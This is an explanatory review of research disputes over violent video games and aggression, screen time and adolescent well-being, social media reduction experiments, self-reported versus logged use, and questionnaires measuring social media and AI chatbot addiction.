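| Cross-sectional surveys, Anderson's best-rated | 0.26 | None | Little change |
| Longitudinal surveys, Prescott | 0.078 | Earlier aggression and other available controls | No bias found |
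| Longitudinal surveys, Drummond and colleagues | 0.059 | Best-controlled estimate from each study | Stays at 0.060 |

Two teams that disagree about almost everything else ended up 0.019 apart.

Drummond and colleagues then asked whether weak methods explained even this small association. They gave each study a point for practices such as preregistration, a standardised aggression measure, and independent ratings of how violent the games were. In the ten studies with three or more points, the average association was 0.012, which was not clearly different from zero. The average was 0.026 in studies with standardised aggression measures and 0.113 in those without. They also checked whether each article cited any work that contradicted its hypothesis. The average association was 0.114 in articles that cited none and 0.032 in the rest, which suggests that researchers' expectations had influenced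 the results.

These comparisons are suggestive, but the studies' methods were not randomly assigned. Research groups tend to reuse the same measures, so differences between measures may partly be differences between groups. Only two of the studies were preregistered. Neither found an association, and Ferguson was an author of both. The analysis of the ten best studies was exploratory. Still, random error in a poor measure normally makes a real association look weaker. Here the association was stronger in studies with unstandardised measures, so it is hard to argue that bad measurement hid a large effect.

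The evidence also went against Bushman's argument that effects accumulate over time, because associations were slightly smaller in longer studies. The effect may fade or may never have existed, but another possible explanation is that the games a child chooses at age 10 don't reliably predict what the same child plays at 14.

### Do the rival meta-analyses agree?

Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele (2019) thought that the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. They reanalysed the meta-analyses by Anderson and Prescott together with Ferguson's *Do Angry Birds Make for Angry Children?* (2015), which focused on children and adolescents because so many earlier studies had used college students. Another team reanalysed Ferguson's data and estimated the association between violent games and aggressive behaviour at 0.055, with a confidence interval from 0.019 to 0.091.

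Meta-analysts usually report an average effect and whether it differs significantly from zero. Mathur and VanderWeele instead examined how the true effects varied across settings. After correcting Anderson's data with a selection model, they estimated that the average effect was 0.14, and that about 76% of the true effects were above 0.10, only 10% were above 0.20, and virtually all were above zero. They concluded that all three meta-analyses indicate that violent games increase aggressive behaviour in the vast majority of settings, but almost always by very little.

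The conclusion is convincing about the size of the association but less convincing about whether games cause it. Anderson's collection mixes experiments with surveys, and if aggressive children everywhere prefer violent games, nearly every survey will find a positive correlation even if games have no effect. *Divergent meta-analyses do not present uniform evidence* makes a related objection, that Mathur and VanderWeele treated the meta-analyses as equally sound. Mathur answered that she and VanderWeele had never claimed to resolve the methodological problems, only to show that some of the apparent conflict came from how researchers report meta-analyses. She also disputed that experiments always provide better evidence, since half an hour of play followed by a laboratory test may reveal little about ordinary life.

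More recent work hasn't ended the disagreement. *The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025) reanalysed openly available data, coded the violence in people's games in more detail, dropped some controls as excessive, and found the familiar association with aggression. Controlling for too much is a real problem. If games made a child more aggressive before a study began, adjusting for aggression at the start removes part of the effect that researchers want to find. But the choice of controls is also a researcher degree of freedom, which each side can use to get the answer it expects. Most of the preregistered studies that Drummond and colleagues counted found no effect, including Przybylski and Weinstein's Registered Report, *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*.

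*Video Games and Health* (Griffioen, Van Rooij and colleagues, 2026), a review funded by the World Health Organization, is the largest recent synthesis and covers 443 reviews and meta-analyses. It maps the hypotheses that researchers have studied, including the one about violent games and aggression, but does not pool the effects, so it provides no new estimate. It also reports that longitudinal studies were rare across most areas of games and health.

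### Whether a small effect matters

Drummond and colleagues said in advance that they would treat any effect below r = 0.10 as not practically meaningful. They admitted that this cutoff was debatable. One of their reviewers wanted it as low as 0.04 and another as high as 0.2.

An association of 0.06 could matter because so many people play violent games. If it is entirely causal and the games raise everyone's aggression by the equivalent amount (d = 0.12), the number of adolescents per million scoring more than two standard deviations above the old average would rise from about 23,000 to about 30,000. If the true figure is the 0.012 from the ten best studies, the number would rise by only about 1,300. Both estimates assume that games affect the most aggressive adolescents as much as everyone else, which these averages can't show.

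Critics call this kind of reasoning speculation, and some cite research finding that society was less violent in periods when consumption of violent games was high. That is also weak evidence, because many other things change from one period to the next. Drummond and colleagues argue more convincingly that an association of 0.06 may not be an effect at all. When the same teenager reports both gaming and fighting, a habit of exaggerating or joking on questionnaires can create a correlation that small. A large sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this error. A reader can therefore agree with Bushman that small effects can matter and still doubt that this one exists.

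### Aggression and violence

Even a real effect on these measures would not necessarily be an effect on violence. Experimenters have measured aggression by the noise blasts a participant gives someone else, or by the amount of hot sauce they put on that person's food. Prescott's longitudinal studies are more relevant because they measured physical aggression outside the laboratory, but this included acts such as hitting a classmate, which is far more common than criminal assault.

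Some researchers have used measures that clinicians validated against outcomes such as conduct disorder or arrest. Drummond and colleagues found five longitudinal samples that used such measures, with 2,920 young people in all, and an average association of −0.005. The confidence interval, from −0.042 to 0.031, excludes even the small association in the full set of studies. Clinical checklists may miss minor changes in ordinary children, so this result doesn't rule out an effect on arguing or shoving. In 2020, the American Psychological Association similarly described a small, reliable association with outcomes such as yelling and pushing but found insufficient evidence that violent games cause violent behaviour.

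## Screen time, well-being and the number of possible analyses

Rates of depression among American teenagers began to climb around 2012, about when most of them swapped flip phones for smartphones. The psychologist Jean Twenge blames the phones and the social media on them. Her paper *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012* (2020) cites large surveys in which heavy users of digital media were more likely to be unhappy, depressed or have risk factors for suicide. Teenagers who used it for about an hour a day were slightly better off than those who never used it, but well-being fell as use rose beyond an hour. In *Why Some Researchers Think I'm Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness*, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2023) reports a larger difference for girls, with depression two to three times as common among those who use social media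 for over four hours a day as among those who use it for an hour at most.

Much of this evidence comes from surveys in which teenagers answer dozens or hundreds of questions. Researchers choose which answers count as well-being, which count as screen use and which other factors to adjust for, so they have far more freedom than when scoring a noise-blast test.

### How to build a specification curve

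In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski measured how much those decisions matter. They used two American surveys, Monitoring the Future and the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, and one British survey, the Millennium Cohort Study, in which parents also rated their children. Together the surveys covered more than 300,000 people between 2007 and 2016.

A specification is one complete way of running the analysis. The Youth Risk Behavior Survey has few enough that they are easy to count. Semken and Rossell (2022), in *Specification Analysis for Technology Use and Teenager Well-Being*, reproduced its curve and describe the choices:

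1. The outcome can be any combination of five yes-or-no questions, one about loneliness and four about suicide. That makes 31 combinations (2⁵ − 1).
2. The analyst can average the answers or record whether the teenager said yes to at least one, which makes 2 options.
3. Technology use can mean television, electronic devices or the average of the two, which makes 3.
4. The analyst can include the control variables or leave them out, which makes 2.

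Multiplying these gives 31 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 372 specifications. Each extra well-being question roughly doubles the number of combinations, so a survey with 25 questions allows more than 33 million before the analyst has chosen anything else. This doubling accounts for most of the 600 million possible analyses that Orben and Przybylski counted across the three surveys. The 600 million figure is a little misleading, since few researchers would pick 13 of 25 questions at random and use their average to measure well-being.

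Orben and Przybylski estimated the association between technology use and well-being for a large sample of the specifications. They sorted the estimates from lowest to highest and plotted them as a curve, with a grid underneath showing the choices behind each point. They summarized the estimates with the median.

The Oxford Internet Institute, where Przybylski was director of research, announced the main results in *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing* (2019). Depending on the specification chosen, a researcher could have reported a negative association, a positive one or none. The typical association was negative but tiny. The 0.4% in the title is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06.

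To give a sense of scale, Orben and Przybylski compared how strongly screen use and other things the same teenagers had reported were associated with well-being. Regularly eating potatoes had nearly as negative an association as screen use did, and wearing glasses had a more negative one. The association was 2.7 times as strong for smoking marijuana as for screen use, and 4.3 times as strong for being bullied.

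### What the average may have hidden

Twenge and Haidt replied in 2020 with Thomas Joiner and Keith Campbell. According to Haidt's later summary, they argued that six analytic choices had together reduced a substantial correlation to nearly zero. *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being* (Twenge, Blake and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar case against another paper by Orben and Przybylski, which used time diaries, and again lists six choices.

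Two of the complaints are that the study's "screen time" mixed social media with television and phone calls, which have weaker links to distress, and that the analysis combined boys with girls, for whom the link is stronger. Twenge and colleagues also objected to using a straight-line correlation when moderate users tend to be best off. *Positive Effects of Digital Technology Use by Adolescents* describes a study of 120,115 British 15-year-olds in which Przybylski himself, with Netta Weinstein, had found such a curve. A straight line fitted to such a curve can be nearly flat even if the heaviest users are doing badly. Most of the technology questions in the diary paper recorded only whether teenagers did an activity, not for how long. The paper also left out some measures of well-being, including one of kindness to others, on which 28.7% of heavy gamers scored low compared with 14.5% of light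 gamers.

The remaining complaint is about the controls, which included parents' distress, closeness to parents and attitudes to school. Suppose that scrolling at night makes teenagers unhappy only because it makes them sleep less. A researcher who compares only teenagers who sleep the same amount will find no effect. Sleep is a mediator here, a step between cause and effect, and holding it constant removes the effect. Twenge and colleagues say that parents' distress may be a mediator too. It may also be a collider, meaning a result of both heavy screen use and low well-being, and adjusting for a collider can distort an association or create one. One of the attitude questions asked how often the teenager felt unhappy at school, so the analysis partly controlled for well-being, the outcome it was trying to measure.

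Haidt and Twenge then reran the code from the three-survey study. They limited the analysis to girls and social media, controlled only for demographics, and used average scores from whole questionnaires instead of answers to single questions. The association rose to the equivalent of about r = 0.20, or 4% of the variance. In the same datasets, they found that a correlation of 0.15 was comparable to those for binge drinking and marijuana use. This is roughly consistent with the original comparison. Orben and Przybylski had found that marijuana's association with well-being was 2.7 times that of screen use, and 0.15 is about two and a half times the original screen-use correlation of 0.06.

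The two camps report similar estimates when they ask the same question. Haidt points out that Orben's own 2020 review put the correlation between social media use and well-being between −0.10 and −0.15 for both sexes combined.

### Which analyses belong on the curve

A median gives a weak specification the same weight as a strong one. Semken and Rossell simulated 1,000 people in whom technology use had no effect on the outcome, but a third factor was related to both. Of the two specifications, the one that adjusted for the third factor correctly gave an effect of about 0, while the one that ignored it gave about 1. The median of the two is 0.5, an error that a larger sample would not have removed. This false effect was significant in all 100 simulations under the test that accompanies specification curves.

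Equal weighting created an effect in that example, but it can also shrink one if many specifications adjust for consequences of use. So the objection doesn't by itself show that Orben and Przybylski's estimate was too low. Their controls for the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, for instance, didn't include sex, although boys' odds of having thought about suicide were less than half those of girls.

Semken and Rossell propose weighting each set of controls by how well the data support it, and reporting each technology and outcome separately. The separate reports changed the picture:

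- In the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, teenagers who used electronic devices for five hours a day or more had 1.88 times the odds of having thought about suicide, compared with those who used none. Heavy television viewers had no higher odds than light viewers.
- In the Millennium Cohort Study, teenagers who spent seven hours a day or more on social media had 2.72 times the odds of reporting depressive symptoms, compared with non-users.
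- According to their parents, however, the heavy social media users had about half the odds of serious emotional and behavioural difficulties (0.49).

The association with self-reported depression in the British data was still large after controls that included closeness to parents and a parent's distress. This suggests that averaging over technologies and outcomes hid more of the association than the disputed controls did.

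The parents' ratings count against Twenge and Haidt's view, because the association reversed when parents rated the teenagers' well-being. Parents may miss their children's misery, or the two questionnaires may measure different things, since the parents' one also covers conduct and hyperactivity. But as in the surveys of gaming and fighting, a correlation can arise just because the same teenager reports both screen use and well-being, and using parents' ratings avoids that problem.

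The weighting doesn't settle the argument about controls either. It favours variables that predict well-being, and a consequence of screen use can predict well-being just as well as a confounder (a common cause of both). Telling them apart requires an argument about what causes what, and often a variable could plausibly be either. A parent's distress may make a child unhappy and also increase the child's screen time, in which case the researcher should adjust for the distress. *Associations of time spent on different types of digital media* (2025), a survey of Swedish adolescents, found that most links between very heavy use and poor health weakened considerably after adjustment for background and health behaviours. We can't tell from this how much of the drop came from removing bias and how much from removing a real effect.

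*What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, by Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, uses this dispute as an example of a specification curve that failed to persuade. They think such curves are good for criticism, because they show which other results a researcher could have reported. The curves are much less useful for finding the answer if the analyses have different estimands, meaning that they try to estimate different quantities. There is no reason to expect the link between television and boys' conduct to be the same as the link between social media and girls' depression. Rohrer and colleagues also warn of an "illusion of probability", in which readers take the most frequent result on the curve to be the most likely one. How often a result appears depends partly on how many near-identical variants the analysts included.

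The same applies to the rerun by Haidt and Twenge. They had theoretical reasons to focus on girls and social media, and their estimate of 0.20 is a fair answer to their question. But they chose their specifications after seeing the first results, and most of their choices raised the estimate.

None of these surveys can show whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or whether unhappy teenagers use it more. Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski (2019), in *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction*, followed the same teenagers over time and found links that were small at best, ran in both directions and differed by sex.

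### Twenty-seven experiments and several answers

Random assignment should settle the direction of causation, and by 2024 there were enough experiments for a meta-analysis. Christopher Ferguson, a leading critic of research on violent games, combined 27 of them in a preregistered analysis. Most asked participants to cut down on social media, while a few had people use it in a laboratory. Ferguson found that using less social media had an average benefit of d = 0.088 (confidence interval −0.018 to 0.197). He concluded that the experiments undermined the causal claims of Haidt and Twenge.

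Rausch and Haidt (2024), in *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, objected that Ferguson's average combined studies that should be kept separate. They kept his effect sizes but regrouped the studies by duration. The ten field experiments lasting at least two weeks gave d = 0.16, the seven lasting a week gave 0.08, and the four lasting less than a week gave −0.17, meaning that people felt worse without social media. Rausch and Haidt attribute the negative figure to withdrawal symptoms, which they say peak after a few days and can last two weeks. If they are right, short experiments make a sign of dependence look like evidence that social media is good for people.

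The explanation is plausible, but the regrouping is weak evidence for it. Jané (2024), in *A Statistical Interrogation of "The Case for Causality, Part 1"*, pointed out that Rausch and Haidt chose the groups after the results were known and could have tried others first. They had also used simple averages that ignored sample size, though they later added the weighted averages given here. Jané used a model that estimated the variation between studies from all 27 experiments, and put the effect for the ten longer ones at 0.177, with an interval that just included zero. The short experiments also differ from the longer ones in ways other than length. In one short experiment, pupils went without their phones for a school day, which is not the same as giving up social media.

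When Jané treated duration as a number of days instead of sorting trials into groups by length, the relationship between duration and effect disappeared. Rausch and Haidt answered that this was due to one ten-week trial, described in *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance*. Its participants cut down on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat but spent more time on apps such as WhatsApp, so their total use didn't fall. That is a good reason to exclude the trial when estimating the effect of using less social media overall, but not when estimating the effect of telling students to limit three apps, because switching to other apps is part of that effect.

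How the studies were coded mattered as much as how they were grouped. In a second article, Rausch and Haidt went through the studies one by one. The strongest evidence in Ferguson's data that social media helps people (d = −0.365) came from an experiment in which 40 people each completed four half-hour sessions: exercising on a treadmill, studying, using social media, and sitting in a quiet room doing nothing. Mood fell during the social media session, but it fell further in the quiet room, which Ferguson used as the control condition. The critics said sitting in the quiet room was an unpleasant task in its own right, and Andrew Lepp, one of the experimenters, sided with them.

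In the third article of the series, David Stein, an independent scholar whom Rausch and Haidt had hired as a research assistant, changed only that value, to +0.27, and the pooled result became significant. Stein's figure is also problematic because it compares people's mood before and after using social media, which drops the comparison between activities that made the study an experiment. Whether half an hour of social media is good or bad for mood depends on what people would otherwise have done with the time, which can't be settled by a coding rule.

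Other corrections are harder to dispute. Ferguson had counted the 40 people as 80, an error he acknowledged, and entered 600 participants for a trial whose analysis included 297. He told Rausch and Haidt he would correct his paper.

| Analysis | Studies | Average d | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ferguson, all experiments | 27 | 0.088 | −0.018 to 0.197 |
| Stein, one effect size changed | 27 | 0.106 | 0.002 to 0.210 |
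| Stein, two effect sizes and three sample sizes changed, two studies dropped | 25 | 0.146 | 0.048 to 0.244 |
| Rausch and Haidt, two weeks or longer | 10 | 0.16 | 0.06 to 0.26 |
| Jané, two weeks or longer | 10 | 0.177 | −0.005 to 0.360 |
| Stein, studies that measured depression or anxiety | 11 | 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.40 |

All the estimates are positive and their intervals overlap heavily, so the argument over whether the first interval includes zero gets more attention than it deserves. Ferguson had said in advance that he would treat effects below d = 0.21 as too small to matter. His interval ends just below that threshold, but the intervals for the longer experiments extend well above it, so they can't rule out an effect he would have considered meaningful.

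The estimate of 0.26 looks the most impressive but needs the most caution. Ferguson gave each study a single effect size, averaged over outcomes such as depression, loneliness and life satisfaction, and didn't say which outcomes he had used. Stein could therefore select the studies that measured depression or anxiety but couldn't isolate the effect on either, and he calls the evidence from these composites very weak. The largest of the 11 trials, with 1,661 participants, had an effect of only 0.09, and larger effects in smaller trials are a warning sign of publication bias. Demand effects are also possible, because people who give up social media for three weeks know they have done so.

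### Large harm behind a small average

The same data can be accurately described as showing a small correlation or a large difference in risk. Suppose that one teenager in ten is a heavy user of social media, and that 20% of heavy users are depressed compared with 10% of everyone else. Heavy users have twice the risk, yet the correlation between heavy use and depression is only about 0.10, and heavy use explains 0.9% of the variance. Heavy use is a poor predictor of who is depressed, because most heavy users aren't depressed and most depressed teenagers aren't heavy users. But if the link is entirely causal, heavy use still accounts for one in eleven cases of depression.

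The average effect in an experiment doesn't show how the effect varies from person to person. Suppose that, in a trial, social media raises distress by an average of d = 0.10. It may have raised everyone's distress by a tenth of a standard deviation, or raised one person in ten's by a full standard deviation and had no effect on the rest. If severe distress means more than two standard deviations above the original average, about 23,000 people per million have it to begin with. That number rises to about 29,000 if everyone is slightly affected and to about 36,000 if a tenth are badly affected.

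Jané calculated that the true effects in Ferguson's 27 experiments ranged mostly from −0.41 to 0.59. This range shows how the average effect varies between studies, not how individual people's responses vary. An experiment in which nobody reacts strongly can have the same average effect as one in which a few people react very strongly.

Uneven harm can make scores vary more in the group that uses social media. In the example, the standard deviation would grow by only about 4%, and a trial would need roughly 4,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Uneven harm is far easier to detect if researchers can say beforehand who is vulnerable, for example people with a history of depression. If those people are the affected tenth, a trial of 1,000 would include about 100 of them, enough to very likely detect an effect of a full standard deviation. Researchers could also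 have each person give up and resume social media several times, to distinguish a consistent reaction from ordinary changes in mood. That works only for effects that appear and fade within weeks.

Studies also have to include vulnerable people. The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research, notes that this literature relies too heavily on samples from the general community and reveals little about adolescents with clinically significant symptoms. *Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health* (2026), a survey of 12- to 15-year-olds in Bradford, reports its results as the share of young people in the city with symptoms above a clinical threshold, which is more informative here than a correlation. It also warns that pupils who are often absent from school tend to have poorer mental health and were less likely to take part.

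Haidt describes two kinds of harm that nearly all these studies would miss. Instagram might do lasting damage only to girls who use it heavily in early puberty, and experiments on college students would not detect that. Or social media might hurt even teenagers who don't use it, because their friends have stopped meeting in person. Haidt calls this a cohort effect, and it would cause comparisons between users and non-users to understate the harm. Both are possible, but so far they mainly explain why evidence of large harm might be missing. To test the first, researchers would need to follow children from before puberty. To test the second, they would need to randomise whole groups, and Haidt has proposed assigning some middle schools at random to go phone-free.

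## Self-reported use and addiction questionnaires

Twenge, Haidt, Orben and Przybylski disagreed about how to analyse surveys, but those surveys mostly relied on teenagers to report their own screen time. Most social media researchers still rely on self-reports, according to *Self‐Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use*. They ask people to estimate their hours, pick a range from a list or rate how often they use an app. Researchers can check these answers against logs that phones and apps can record automatically.

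### How well reports match the logs

In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (2021), Parry, Davidson and colleagues pooled 66 comparisons of self-reported and logged use, mostly of phones, from 44 studies covering about 52,000 people. The two measures correlated at 0.38 (confidence interval 0.33 to 0.42), so they shared about 14% of their variance.

The errors had no consistent direction. Parry and colleagues also had 49 comparisons of average reported use with average logged use. People reported too much in 23, too little in 23, and came within 5% of the log in only three. When pooled, the reports were 21% above the logs, but the confidence interval ran from 6% below to 54% above.

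Self-reports can correlate highly with logs even when they are inaccurate. In the most extreme study, 45 people reported an average of 73 minutes when their logs showed 4, yet the two measures correlated at 0.87. Those answers would be useless for estimating how long people spend online, but a researcher could still use them to test whether heavy users are less happy than light users, because they put people in nearly the right order. With a correlation of 0.38, much of the order is wrong too.

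Part of the mismatch comes from errors in the logs. Some logs count apps running in the background as use, and a phone's log misses time on a laptop. Parry and colleagues still expect logs to be more reliable than memory.

### Random errors and errors tied to mood

Suppose that actual use correlates with low mood at 0.10 and that logs record use perfectly. If people's reporting errors are unrelated to their mood, the expected correlation between reported use and low mood is 0.10 multiplied by the correlation between reported and logged use, or 0.10 × 0.38 = 0.038. Statisticians call this weakening attenuation. A study needs about 780 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10, and about 5,400 for one of 0.038.

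Studies that use logs typically find weaker links between social media use and well-being than surveys do. If the errors in self-reports were purely random, surveys would understate the harm of social media, and the correlations of −0.10 to −0.15 in Orben's 2020 review would correspond to −0.26 to −0.39 with logged use. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* describes the correlations between logged screen time and well-being as low to nonexistent. Total screen time mixes many activities, so the comparison isn't exact, but the weaker links are hard to explain if the errors are random.

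Errors tied to mood could make a survey find an association between use and low mood when none exists. Suppose that use is unrelated to mood, but unhappy people tend to overestimate their use. If the part of reported use that can't be predicted from the logs correlates with low mood at only 0.11, then reported use will correlate with low mood at about 0.10.

There is some evidence for such errors. *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students* cites earlier research in which people who were more depressed and lonely, and less satisfied with their lives, misreported their use by more. Larger errors would create an association only if they leaned in one direction, and unhappy people might overestimate as often as they underestimate.

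*Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* found that students overestimated their use, and that women did so by more than men. Among 319 students, women reported 169 minutes of social media a day and logged 111, while men reported 110 and logged 88. The gap between women and men was 59 minutes in the reports and 23 in the logs, or about 0.47 and 0.25 standard deviations. Because women also report more depression on average, errors like these would enlarge the correlation between self-reported social media use and depression in any analysis that combined the sexes without adjusting for sex.

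Self-reports don't always mislead. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* tracked the phones of 495 adolescents for three weeks and then asked about their social media use. On average, their reports didn't differ significantly from the phone logs, and both measures were related to parent-rated behaviour problems. Their reports of use over the past year matched the logs less well, which suggests that researchers should ask about a short, recent period.

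People may also misreport what they use a service for. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) describes a study in which 92.9% of students showed companionship-style behaviour in their chatbot logs, but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. Students may not notice or admit how they use chatbots, or the researchers may have counted ordinary friendliness as companionship. For example, a student who mentions a bad day while asking for help with an essay may not report that as companionship.

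### How a habit becomes an addiction score

Researchers often ask people about symptoms of addiction to a medium instead of hours of use. These scores match logged use even less well than self-reported hours do. Parry and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 across 40 comparisons. Addiction scales are therefore a poor substitute for a measure of use, though the low correlation is not a defect in itself, since someone can use a phone for hours without being addicted to it.

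Most of the scales adapt criteria for alcohol and drug problems. The Social Media Craving Scale, for instance, is a reworded alcohol craving scale. Gaming scales often use the criteria for internet gaming disorder, which the American Psychiatric Association modelled largely on gambling and substance use and listed in 2013 as a condition needing more research. Many social media scales use six components of addiction that the psychologist Mark Griffiths proposed. *The Bergen Facebook Addiction Scale*, a study of women with eating disorders, gives examples from a short internet addiction test that uses the same six components.

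| Component | What the test asks about | A harmless reason to say yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salience | Feeling preoccupied with the internet | Planning a trip |
| Mood modification | Blocking out disturbing thoughts about your life | Watching a comedy after a bad day |
| Tolerance | Saying "just a few more minutes" | Wanting to finish an article |
| Withdrawal | Feeling low, moody or nervous when offline | Waiting for an important message |
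| Relapse | Trying to cut down and failing | Wishing, without much urgency, to read more books |
| Conflict | Your work suffering | Hard to think of one |

Tolerance is the clearest example of the difficulty. In drinkers, it means needing more alcohol to get the same effect, but a Facebook user who feels an urge to use it more may just like it. *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* examined the two most popular scales for social media and concluded that their salience and tolerance items measure engagement, so including them inflates the number of people who appear to have a problem. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using an international survey of schoolchildren.

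The number of people a questionnaire classifies as addicted depends as much on the cut-off as on the questions. On the Bergen Facebook scale, people rate six statements from 1 to 5. One common rule classifies them as addicted if they score at least 3, the middle of the scale, on four of the six. Other researchers use the total score and set the cut-off at either above 12 or above 18. Someone who gives the middle answer to every statement scores 18, and so counts as having a problem under the lower cut-off but not the higher one. *Social Networking Sites and Addiction* reports that a national study in Hungary classified 4.5% of 5,961 adolescents as at risk. Estimates in some other samples have reached 34%.

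### Addicted to friends

Satchell, Fido and colleagues tested these methods in *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)* by applying them to offline friendship, which nobody considers a disorder. They took four published social media scales and replaced "Facebook" or "social media" with "spending time with friends", which produced 37 statements such as "I become irritable if I am unable to spend time with friends". They preregistered the study and gave the questionnaire to 807 people recruited through 11 British universities.

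The questionnaire passed the usual checks. The answers fell into three groups, which the team called social rumination, life disruption and affective reactions. When 313 people answered again four weeks later, their scores for the three groups correlated with their earlier scores at 0.72 to 0.86. People with higher scores spent more time with friends (r = 0.14 to 0.39), and some of the scores rose with neuroticism and risk-taking. Researchers had used correlations like these as evidence that the original scales were valid.

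Satchell and colleagues then classified 69% of the sample as addicted to their friends under a lenient rule, which required a score of 3 or more on at least 19 of the 37 statements. Under a strict rule, which required that score on all 37, they classified only five people (0.62%) as addicted. The two estimates came from the same answers but differed by a factor of more than 100.

The 69% figure slightly exaggerates the case against the original scales because it uses a looser cutoff of 19 statements out of 37, barely more than half, instead of four out of six, or two-thirds. If the counts were roughly bell-shaped, a two-thirds cutoff would have classified about 36% of the sample as addicted, which is still absurd. The middle answer also meant "neither agree nor disagree" here, whereas on the Bergen scale it describes how often something happens.

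Some of the statements describe real trouble, such as neglecting a partner or relatives to see friends, but the average score for life disruption was 2.37 out of 5, compared with 3.34 for social rumination. The rumination group contained 20 statements, one more than the lenient rule required for addiction, so a person could count as addicted by often thinking about friends, without reporting any disruption.

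The friend study shows that consistent answers and plausible correlations can't distinguish a disorder from a strong interest. *Salience and tolerance* cites it for this reason, as an illustration of inflated prevalence. The study does not show that nobody has a serious problem with social media, or that every pastime will produce addicts. Satchell and colleagues describe an earlier satire about Star Wars card games, in which the researchers could not classify regular players as addicted. The British Psychological Society's article on the friend study mentions another satirical precedent, the term "Internet Addiction Disorder", which the psychiatrist Ivan Goldberg reportedly coined as satire in 1995.

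### Questionnaires about AI

Researchers have built scales for AI in a similar way. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, 21 of them published in 2025. Almost all were surveys, and more than half used students. The researchers had borrowed items from scales for social media, smartphones and computers, and in one case seven items from a scale for fast food addiction.

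One of the scales included these statements:

- "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT"
- "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend"
- "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information"

The first is about losing control and the second about attachment. Anyone who finds ChatGPT more convenient than a search engine could agree with the third. Adding them together produces a single score. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* similarly warns that measures of AI dependence may confuse emotional dependence with reliance on a tool.

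Other scales don't match their names. A widely reused scale called Dependence on AI covers the need to maintain an up-to-date image and the fear of becoming obsolete, which could trouble someone who hardly uses AI. Dagnino and colleagues also compared the stated subject of each study with what its items measured. Seven studies defined the problem as relying on AI for thinking, but only two of them used items that mainly measured this. Six studies focused on emotional dependence, and one of them used items that mainly measured it.

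To validate a scale, researchers usually ask experts to review the items, try them on a small group, and check that people answer them consistently. For *Problematic generative AI use and mental health risks among Chinese university students*, four researchers reviewed eight items adapted mostly from internet and smartphone scales, and 32 students tried them out. The final scale's reliability was high, at 0.91 out of 1, but high reliability doesn't show that a scale is valid.

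Next, researchers compare the scores with other measures. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale adapts the criteria for internet gaming disorder. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* reports that its developers tested it on 1,040 Taiwanese adults and found that scores rose with time spent on ChatGPT and with depression. Both results would be expected if the scale measures addiction, but enthusiasts also spend more time on ChatGPT, and depressed people may describe many of their habits more harshly. The friend questionnaire passed similar tests.

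Some scales are developed on the assumption that the problem exists. *Development of the GAI Dependence Scale* gathered material for its items by asking people what characterises those who are "overly dependent" on generative AI. *Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Addiction Scale for Researchers* labels the top quarter of scorers "high", so about a quarter of the people in the sample used to set the threshold will have a high score however little they use AI. The paper clearly describes the scale as a screening tool that can't diagnose addiction.

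Some newer scales try to avoid the addiction model. Yankouskaya and colleagues (2025) developed a 12-item questionnaire about dependence on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they thought that basing questions on addiction symptoms oversimplified people's relationship with these models. The AI Attachment Scale measures people's bond with AI. Its developers tested 15 items in five studies with 1,259 people and distinguished between emotional closeness, using AI in place of human contact, and treating an AI with respect or moral concern.

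Attachment need not be harmful, however. When the company behind the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users described grief, anger and distress. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares these reactions to withdrawal, but people also grieve after a break-up. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* suggests that researchers could tell the difference by testing its hypothesis that difficulty adapting to the loss of a particular AI predicts lasting distress or trouble in daily life, beyond what general dependence on AI predicts.

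### Whether AI addiction exists

In *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) argued that it was too early to speak of "ChatGPT addiction". They knew of at least four scales for it, all based on substance-use criteria. In their view, calling a behaviour an addiction requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impaired functioning, which research on chatbots had not provided. They worried that the label would lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

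Dagnino and colleagues found that scores on addiction-style scales consistently rose with depression, but they could not tell which causes which. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, rated the evidence as relatively weak for 16 of 22 sets of findings and moderate for the other six. Yan selected and rated the studies alone, so another reviewer might have rated the evidence differently.

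The best evidence that people can become addicted to chatbots comes from users who say they can't stop. UBC Engineering's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* describes a study of 334 Reddit posts in which users reported disrupted work and relationships. Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* reports that researchers found all six components of addiction in 318 posts by teenagers, including relapse days or weeks after an attempt to quit. These posts describe the loss of control and harm that critics ask for as evidence of addiction. They can't show how common such cases are, because people who are content with their chatbot have little reason to write about quitting.

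Users may also be too quick to call themselves addicted. To Vima's *Could it be that we aren't as addicted to social media* describes an experiment with 824 adults in which researchers suggested to some that frequent Instagram use might be an addiction. Most of those people accepted the idea, and many were willing to call themselves addicted without having symptoms. Failed attempts to quit and lost jobs are therefore better evidence of addiction than users' own use of the word.

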